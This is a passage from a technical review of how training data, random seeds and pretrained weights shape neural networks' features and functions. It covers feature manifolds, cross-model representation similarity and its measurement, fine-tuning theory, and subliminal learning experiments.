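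Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the loop survived. Many other words also vary with the season, and their counts carry the same information. This is good evidence that the training data shape a model's features. It also suggests that deleting the most obvious source of a feature may not remove it. (Whether separately trained language models end up with matching features is a further question.)

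### Changing the features and watching the output

A network can contain features that never affect its output, so researchers test these curves by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters are on the line, although its input is a list of tokens with no character counts. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A match means the line is nearly full. Near the end of the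 network, the model represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

When the team erased the subspace containing the curve, predictions became much worse where a line break came next and changed little elsewhere. They also tested a more precise change on a prompt where the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Subtracting the average activation for a count of 42 and adding the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, also disrupted the prediction by drawing attention away from the previous line break. One interpretation is that the model applied a pattern from code to ordinary prose.

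Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two routes between activations in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven answers form a loop. When the team moved an activation along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, the usual way to steer a model's character traits, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. Around the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer of the right type. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, straight paths took the outputs on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range as paths that followed the shape of the activations.

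The circle example suggests why. A straight line between opposite points passes through the centre, where g_c equals −c, and training on the circle did not determine c. Similarly, the later layers of a language model may never have received activations from the middle of the weekday loop during training. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a normal sequence of answers. The activations they found lay closer to the curve than a straight line did, although the match was loose when the concept was age.

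Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the models use the curves. The experiments changed activations during single runs, not weights, so they do not measure how easily further training would reshape a curve.

### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the vectors that language models assign to individual tokens, before using any context, lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a distance r. On a manifold, a graph of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r has a constant slope at short distances, equal to the manifold's dimension. A significant change in slope is therefore evidence that the vectors don't lie on a manifold.

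The test rejected a smooth, gently curved manifold at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and at a similar rate of about one in a thousand in three other models. The remaining tokens passed, but this does not show that they lie on a manifold. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens. For GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates were 20 or less and another quarter were 531 or more. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection may reflect a very tightly curved surface instead of a true break. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they tested only the vectors.

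Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is a finite set of points, so it has dimension zero. A "data manifold" of text can therefore only be an approximation that holds over some range of distances.

These objections seriously weaken theories that assume one smooth surface with the same dimension throughout, including the scaling argument for language models. They weaken the work on months or line lengths much less, because that work concerns particular features in particular layers. The argument about c still holds because it doesn't require smoothness. It applies to any set of training inputs on which two available functions agree, however jagged the set is.

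### What follows for later change

A manifold describes where the inputs lie but does not determine what the outputs should be. The model could be retrained to output x instead of y on the same circle. Similarly, networks in the random-label experiment learned random labels for unchanged photographs. A low-dimensional data manifold is therefore no evidence that pretraining has made a model's behaviour permanent, even on familiar inputs.

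Later training has more freedom to change the function away from the manifold, but doing so can also change the outputs on it. Setting c did not, because c doesn't affect outputs on the circle, but most weights in a real network affect both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the model also has an adjustable constant b, so that it computes y + b + c(x² + y² − 1), with b and c both starting at zero. Gradient descent on the single example at (2, 0) with target 6 ends at b = 0.6 and c = 1.8. The new answer is right, but every answer on the circle is now too high by 0.6. Training on the old examples along with the new one brings b back to zero and c to 2.

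Sharma and Kaplan suggest that fine-tuning might amount to zooming in on a small region of a manifold the network already learned in pretraining. If so, a network should need little fine-tuning when a task requires finer distinctions among things it already represents, such as telling apart two similar legal clauses. They did not test this conjecture, and it does not address how much training a network would need to represent something new.

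## Whether separately trained networks reach the same result

Researchers can test how far data fixes a network's function by training the same network several times on the same data with different random seeds. The seed is the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the data alone determined the function, as Betker claimed, the trained networks would give the same outputs.

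### Equal test scores, different functions

In an early and much-cited paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same examples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the examples.

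On new examples like those in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two copies gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on a challenge set where the shortcut of only checking for matching words fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, while random guessing would score 50 per cent.

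The copies were reasonably consistent in five of the challenge set's six main categories. They varied where word matching and grammar give different answers, presumably because few training examples distinguish the two. Pretraining and the fine-tuning data together therefore did not determine what BERT would do with these sentences. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used grammar and those that used word matching lie in separate basins of the loss.

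In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They looked for this problem with stress tests, which measure behaviour that ordinary test data does not cover. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed changed the stress-test results but not the ordinary test scores.

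They distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. Some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks do predict cancer in the training images, so every well-trained copy should learn to use them and fail in the same way when they are missing. Underspecification makes copies fail in different ways, so training several copies can help engineers tell which problem they have. Misleading data needs correcting, while an underspecified function needs data or constraints that rule out the unwanted solutions.

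Small differences in ordinary test scores should be read with more caution, because some runs do better by luck on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the actual test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs really did differ in quality. A range of 0 to 66 per cent is far too wide to be due to this kind of luck.

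Image classifiers gave a more favourable picture of convergence. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, other settings and seed. They saved about 150,000 checkpoints and described each by its predicted probabilities for all 50,000 training images. With ten classes, that takes 450,000 independent numbers. Yet three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the pattern of distances between checkpoints, and 50 dimensions captured 98 per cent. (This manifold is made of networks' predictions, whereas a data manifold is made of inputs.)

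All these networks were learning the same labels, so their similar predictions at the end of training are less interesting than the similar path their predictions took during training. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels quickly joined this path when training switched to the true labels, so the earlier training left little trace in their predictions for those images.

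On test images, architecture mattered much more. The median error was 9.6 per cent for a large residual network, a design suited to images, and 39.7 per cent for a fully connected one, although both had almost no error on the training images. Networks with the same architecture tended to make similar mistakes. For these classifiers, the data and the architecture together nearly fixed the function on familiar inputs, but the data alone did not.

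### Language models pretrained from different seeds

These older experiments involved fine-tuning or small image classifiers, but more recent work repeats the pretraining of language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the Pile. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was very stable across runs. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

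Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was about 0.5 at the end of training. With four answer options used equally often, that means two runs chose the same option on about 62 per cent of questions. Part of the disagreement probably comes from near-ties, since models this small are unsure of many answers and a slight change in probability can change which option comes first.

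Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five runs at each model size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each token. This measure detects differences that a comparison of top choices would miss. For example, if one model gives "all" and "the" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both favour "all", but the divergence from the first to the second is 0.23.

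The similarity between runs rose and fell during training. For the first 16 steps, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and the runs barely differed. They became more similar until about step 256, as each learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while they were learning to use context, and slowly converged again afterwards. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were approaching the text's true distribution even while they diverged from one another.

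Runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs converged well on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but they differed more on rare words at the end of training than before it began. This supports the weaker version of Betker's claim, which requires a large enough network, and suggests that convergence comes last where data is scarce. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues list contains ten models with seven billion weights, and its checkpoints are not public. Nobody can yet use public models to check whether the trend continues at the size of current systems.

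### How to compare representations

Researchers can also compare two networks' internal features by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network, such as two photographs, also have similar representations in the other. They compare these relationships rather than individual feature values because swapping or rotating features can leave a network's function unchanged.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this for all pairs of inputs at once:

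1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record their representations.
2. For each network, make an n × n table K of the dot products between representations.
3. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average, which gives K̄.
4. Compute CKA = Σ K̄_A K̄_B / (‖K̄_A‖·‖K̄_B‖), where the sum runs over matching entries and ‖·‖ is the square root of a table's sum of squares.

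The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a network's features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the result.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses less information. It compares the k other inputs closest to each input in one network with the k closest in the other. The score is the fraction that appear in both sets, averaged over all inputs.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that network A places two cats at 0 and 1 on a line, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two cars at 20 and 21, and that network B swaps the positions of the cats and the dogs. Every picture keeps the same nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 1, but CKA is only 0.25 because the overall layout has changed. Conversely, if each group held 100 pictures and B shuffled them within each group, CKA would stay close to 1 while most nearest neighbours changed.

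### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same world.

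This goes beyond Betker's claim in one respect. If it is right, two large datasets that describe the same world would lead to the same representation, so the choice between them would matter less than Betker thought.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely in which items they represented as neighbours. In earlier experiments, researchers had joined the first layers of one network to the later layers of another, sometimes with only a simple learned map between them, and the combined network worked.

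Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations will work. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also have an inductive bias towards simple functions, which narrows the set of representations further.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Each event in this world has exactly one image and exactly one description, with nothing lost in either. A learner sees which observations occur close together in time and adjusts its representations so that, up to a constant, the dot product of two observations equals

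log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, this is log 4, or about 1.39, whether the learner sees images or text. Both learners end up with the same table of dot products.

Real images and text do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information shared by the two inputs to limit agreement between models, and found that more detailed captions raised it. They also expect systems built for one narrow purpose to be exceptions. The highest agreement between language and vision models in their main comparison was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of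 major differences.

### How much similarity arises by chance

A score of 0.16 means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this baseline depends heavily on the measure. For neighbour overlap, the average chance score is k/(n − 1), however wide the networks are. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance.

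For CKA and similar spectral measures, the score expected by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width of the representation and n is the number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA when one network's inputs are randomly re-paired with the other's: √(D_A·D_B)/(n − 1), where D is the effective number of directions over which a network spreads its representations. With 1,000 inputs, two networks score about 0.10 by chance if each uses 100 directions, and about 0.50 if each uses 500. Larger models are usually wider, so their CKA could rise with size even if they had nothing in common.

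Choosing which layers to compare also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers often try every pair and report the best score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, and deeper networks have more. The highest of 900 chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassigned captions to images, repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layer pair, and did this many times. They then set a threshold c that only about five per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

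(observed score − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the observed score is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, and they no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on an overall geometry.

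### How fine and how global the agreement is

In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest one per cent, and an item may count as a neighbour only because nothing more similar is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is tiny but still far above chance. In the larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that names the same make of car.

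The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, so that it always covered the closest one per cent of the collection. The models agreed about broad categories but not about finer similarities. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, agreement with the vision model also stopped rising with scores on reasoning tests, although it partly continued to rise with scores on simpler language tests.

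Pairs of models trained on the same kind of input overlapped much more than pairs of one vision model and one language model. In collections of one million and 15 million items, two language models or two vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. These results are more relevant to whether training data fixes what a network learns, because the models in each pair saw much more similar data.

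In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that the two measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The contrast in results might therefore come from the use of distances rather than from the difference between local and global structure.

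To separate these, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they compared the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. It was significantly above chance in all 204 pairs after calibration, and generally rose with model size.

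You et al. then put both networks' distances on a common scale and gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the networks disagreed about its length. The weight was exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)|/τ), so at τ = 0.1 a ten per cent difference reduces it to 0.39. At this setting, local agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original value and global agreement to 35 per cent. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement, but the tendency for agreement to rise with model size also weakened at both scales. They concluded that networks converge on relationships much more than on distances, whether local or global.

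Shi and colleagues replied to both papers in October 2026. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score is mostly a local measure. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they showed no established trend with size. These findings considerably weaken the tree-based evidence for global convergence.

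Shi and colleagues object to Gröger and colleagues that calibration can itself remove a real trend. The threshold for a best-layer score tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers that produced the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. Calibration turns these scores into 0.25 and 0.15, so the larger model seems less similar. Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 models, where calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four model families they tested.

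Neighbour overlap also has problems. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did not, the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed in the middle layers of one model family. Some families also included models of only three sizes, too few to establish a trend.

The best-supported finding is that vision and language models overlap, well above chance, in which things they represent as broadly similar. Whether this overlap grows as the models improve depends on the models, the layers and the preprocessing. It is still unclear whether the models converge globally, because the evidence for it is not strong and the evidence against it is weaker than it first seemed.

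### Translating between embedding spaces

A more practical test is to convert one network's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent inputs, into another's. Given both networks' embeddings of the same inputs, a simple map is sometimes enough. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues, who found that a rotation (possibly with a reflection) could translate between separately trained models that each handle both images and text.

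Jha and colleagues (2025) addressed the harder problem of translating vectors between spaces without any paired examples. Their method relies on cycle consistency, meaning that translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.

This condition alone is not enough. If both networks arranged the days of the week in an evenly spaced loop, one translator could turn Monday into Tuesday, Tuesday into Wednesday and so on, and a second could shift every day back, making the round trip perfect. Matching the overall shape of the two collections would not reveal the mistake either, because the shifted loop has the same shape. Unpaired translation can work only if the spaces share enough irregularities to rule out such alternatives, so its success is evidence that they have a good deal of structure in common.

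Koepke and colleagues doubt that these methods scale. They include the work of Jha and colleagues among results from restricted settings that do not extend to realistic collections of images and text, but their specific example is a different study, which matched images to words using datasets with only 100 classes. In their own experiments, they measured neighbours and did not test a translator. Their doubt is well founded for translation between images and text, where fine similarities differ. It is less justified for two text models, since models of the same kind kept much of their agreement in very large collections.

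### Why similar representations do not mean the same function

Two networks can have the same representation but use it differently in later layers. If both represented animals identically, but one output the species and the other output whether the animal was dangerous, any measure that compares only their representations would give them a perfect similarity score.

Two networks can also have a high CKA score when their representations differ in ways that affect their outputs. Suppose each network has two features. The first is the same in both networks and varies a hundred times as much as the second, while the second feature in one network is unrelated to the second in the other. CKA would differ from 1 by about one part in a hundred million. But if the last layer ignored the first feature and multiplied the second by a large number, the networks' outputs would be unrelated. Small features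 like this matter if they carry a rare but important distinction, such as whether a request is harmful.

The result of a comparison also depends on the inputs used. A score computed on Wikipedia pictures measures agreement only on such pictures. McCoy's copies of BERT would have seemed almost interchangeable to anyone who tested them only on ordinary sentence pairs, and comparing their representations on those same pairs would also have missed how they differ on other inputs.

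Computing the same function also doesn't guarantee similar representations, as the two-layer linear network showed earlier. Shi and colleagues tested whether training produces such differences in a linear autoencoder, a two-layer linear network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They trained many copies by ordinary gradient descent and counted a pair as matching if its CKA was at least 0.99. None of 48 pairs matched at any finite amount of data. In the limit of infinite data, where all the best solutions compute the same function, none of 500 pairs matched.

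With weight decay, the representations matched reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. The data fixed the function here, but whether the features matched depended on the training procedure. Weight decay had a weaker effect in image classifiers. With 250,000 training images, the neighbours overlapped enough to count as a match in all 96 pairs of runs even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

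## Why fine-tuning carries the pretrained function forward

Fine-tuning datasets are usually small, so many functions fit them perfectly. Training from pretrained weights tends to reach a different one of these functions than training from random weights. A model's behavior on inputs outside the fine-tuning set therefore depends partly on its pretrained weights. Theorists have worked out this dependence exactly for a few simple networks.

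### Lazy and rich training

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and computes u·v·x, and training has to raise the product u·v by 1. If both weights start at 100, each only has to grow to about 100.005. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1.005, about ten times its starting value.

The gradient of the output with respect to u is v·x, so v·x acts as the feature that u multiplies. This feature changes by 0.005 per cent when the weights start at 100, so training is lazy, but it grows tenfold when they start at 0.1, so training is rich.

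In lazy training, a network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

With x = 1 and weights that start at 100, this approximation is almost exact. With weights that start at 0.1, it predicts that the output will rise by 0.18, but the output actually rises by 1.

Where the approximation holds, a gradient step on one input x′ changes the output for another input x in proportion to

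K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. In fine-tuning, θ₀ is the pretrained weights, so pretraining affects the result in two ways. The pretrained function is the first term of the approximation, and it survives on any input x for which K(x, x′) is zero for every fine-tuning example x′. The kernel also determines how far a new lesson spreads. Correcting a model's answer about French contracts will also change its answers about Belgian ones if the gradients for the two are similar, and will leave its recipes alone if those gradients are perpendicular.

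In rich training the features change as well, so this approximation fails and the influence of pretraining is harder to calculate.

### A penalty that depends on pretraining

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves both cases for a diagonal linear network, which predicts y = Σ β_i·x_i. Each coefficient is a difference of two products, β_i = v_i⁺w_i⁺ − v_i⁻w_i⁻. The hidden weights w serve as the network's features, and the output weights v determine how much it uses them.

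Gradient descent with very small steps first fits the network to the pretraining task. Before training on the new task, the team combines the positive and negative hidden weights and resets all the output weights to the same value γ. The reset returns every coefficient to zero, so fine-tuning starts with the pretrained features but not the pretrained function.

Anguita and colleagues proved that, among all the functions that fit the new data, fine-tuning reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. When γ is zero, the penalty on a coefficient β is

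q(β) = (s/4)·[1 − √(1 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z)], where z = 2β/s.

Here s is the strength of the feature, given by

s = 2c(1 + λ)·[1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²)],

where β_PT is the coefficient that pretraining learned and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The number λ lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the hidden weights started out larger than the output weights. The more pretraining used a feature, the greater its strength and the less it costs to use again.

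When the coefficients are small compared with the strengths, the total penalty is proportional to Σ β²/s. In the earlier problem with a single training example, any coefficients with b1 + 2·b2 = 2 fit perfectly, so the penalty determines which of them are chosen. Suppose pretraining left the first feature with a strength of 1 and the second with a strength of 0.01. Minimising b1²/1 + b2²/0.01 under this constraint gives about (1.92, 0.04). On the new input (1, 0), this model outputs 1.92, while the solution with the smallest squared norm outputs 0.4. With the two strengths swapped, the coefficients are about (0.005, 0.998) and the output is 0.005.

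Gradient descent finds these solutions because the strengths scale how fast the coefficients grow. If only the output weights change, the coefficient b_i grows at a rate proportional to w_i²·x_i. With squared hidden weights of 1 and 0.01 and the training input (1, 2), b_1 grows 50 times as fast as b_2. Both stop growing once the output reaches 2.

A second fine-tuning example whose input pointed in a different direction would remove this influence, whatever the strengths were.

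### Reusing old features or searching for new ones

Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes, which differ in whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich and whether it depends on pretraining. The exact penalty gives the following results for the same example if pretraining learned coefficients of 1 and 0.01:

| Fine-tuning regime | Weights before pretraining | Learned (b1, b2) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
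| Lazy, depends on pretraining | tiny c, λ = 1 | (1.90, 0.05) | 1.90 |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | tiny c, λ = −0.99 | (0.59, 0.70) | 0.59 |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | tiny c, λ approaching −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | very large c | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.40 |

The value of λ does not affect which function pretraining learns. The first three rows could therefore describe networks that learned the same function from the same pretraining data and then fitted the same new example, yet their outputs for (1, 0) differ. Even knowing a pretrained network's output for every input is not enough to predict how fine-tuning will change those outputs.

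The table also shows a trade-off between reusing old features and using few features. If the penalty grows like β^p, the formula for q makes the penalty proportional to s^(1−p). Doubling a feature's strength s therefore halves its penalty when p = 2, as in lazy training, but has no effect when p = 1, which favours solutions with few features. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights can give both the full preference for old features and the full preference for few features. The rich regime that depends on pretraining is a compromise between the two.

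Which regime generalises best depends on the new task. In their calculations and simulations, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining did best when the task used exactly the pretrained features. The compromise regime did best when the task used a small subset of them, and the rich regime with little dependence on pretraining did best when the task used none.

To test whether starting weights matter in a realistic network, the team pretrained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this for fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers' weights before pretraining (the counterpart of a negative λ) improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the weights reduced it. After fine-tuning, the last layer's representation used fewer dimensions, and nearly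 all of them came from the pretrained representation, as the theory predicts for the compromise regime.

This result supports the theory's general direction but not its formulas. Accuracy did not always follow the order of the scaling factors, although the exceptions were not statistically significant. The ResNet is also nonlinear, and the experiment could not control how many features the two tasks shared.

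### Learning a feature that pretraining missed

Fine-tuning does not ordinarily begin by resetting the function to zero. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) analysed a similar network that keeps its pretrained coefficients. In the limit where each feature's hidden and output weights have nearly equal size, a feature that pretraining did not use has the penalty |β|. A feature that pretraining did use has no penalty if its coefficient keeps its sign, and a penalty of 2|β| if the sign flips.

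If pretraining produced the coefficients (1, 0), fine-tuning on the example b1 + 2·b2 = 2 ends at (2, 0), which has no penalty. If pretraining produced (−1, 0), fine-tuning ends at (0, 1), because reusing the first feature would require changing the sign of its coefficient.

Without noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the correct function with high probability from a number of examples on the order of

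s + f₀ + m·log d.

In this formula, d is the number of possible features, s is the number that the new task needs, m is the number of needed features that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f₀ is the number of irrelevant features it passed on. If d is a million, s is 100, m is 2 and f₀ is zero, fine-tuning needs about 128 examples, ignoring constant factors. A sparse search from scratch needs s·log d examples, or about 1,400. The proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs. With noisy data, training has to stop early, the proven bound is larger, and irrelevant features from pretraining may remain.

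Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for a nonlinear network. The new task is a sum of m + 1 rectified linear units, and the network has already learned m of them in pretraining. It also has one spare hidden unit with a tiny weight vector pointing in a random direction. Fine-tuning learns the missing feature from on the order of d samples, where d is the input dimension, however large m is. Learning all the features from scratch requires at least on the order of m·d samples.

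The proof relies on training the output layer much faster than the hidden layer. The direction of a hidden unit's weights then changes at a rate inversely proportional to their squared length. A spare unit with length 0.01 turns 10,000 times as fast as a pretrained unit with length 1, so it can learn the new feature before the pretrained units move noticeably.

The assumptions are strong: the inputs are Gaussian, the features are perpendicular and of equal length, d is at least on the order of m², and pretraining has learned its m features perfectly. Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, using random rather than perpendicular features. Training both layers at the same speed, as in ordinary full fine-tuning, damaged the old features and gave worse results on new data than training the output layer faster, though both methods reached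 almost zero training error.

Together, these proofs show that fine-tuning can do more than rearrange features from pretraining. In these models, old features make a new one easier to learn, because the network does not have to relearn the old ones from the fine-tuning data. The proofs do not show that ordinary fine-tuning of a language model has the same advantage.

### Fine-tuned networks in one basin

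Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found a sign that fine-tuned networks stay near their starting point. They fine-tuned pairs of image classifiers separately from the same pretrained weights, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. These intermediate networks performed about as well as the fine-tuned pair, so the pair lay in a single basin of low loss. Pairs trained from random weights had a barrier of high loss between them.

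Two networks in the same basin can compute different functions. In the two-coefficient example, every point on the line b1 + 2·b2 = 2 has zero loss, so (1.92, 0.04) and (0.4, 0.8) are in the same basin even though they give different outputs for the input (1, 0). Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also end up in different basins, as happened with McCoy's copies of BERT.

### Subliminal learning

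The influence of starting weights is clearest when the fine-tuning data seem to have nothing to do with what the model learns. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered such an effect and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A hidden instruction tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
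2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on these lists without seeing the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The linear approximation suggests why this can happen. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and that learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the gradient of some unrelated output at θ₀. The teacher's unrelated output then changes by about JΔ, even though nobody trained it to change. If the student takes one gradient step towards matching this output, with step size η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's movement gives

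Δ·(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the unrelated output did not change at all. If the teacher learned the trait in a single gradient step, the student's step also reduces the error on the trait, provided that the steps are small.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its trait is a, and its unrelated output is a + b. In the teacher, a increases to 1, so the unrelated output also rises to 1. Training the student to match this output by gradient descent takes it to a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives it half of the trait. If a different student computed the unrelated output as b − a, training it on the same target would take it to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives it the opposite trait.

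*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this proof covers only the student's first update near the shared weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect continues over a full training run. Their network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits using only the first ten outputs. They then trained the student, which started from the same initial weights, to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised real digits with an average accuracy of 55 per cent, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

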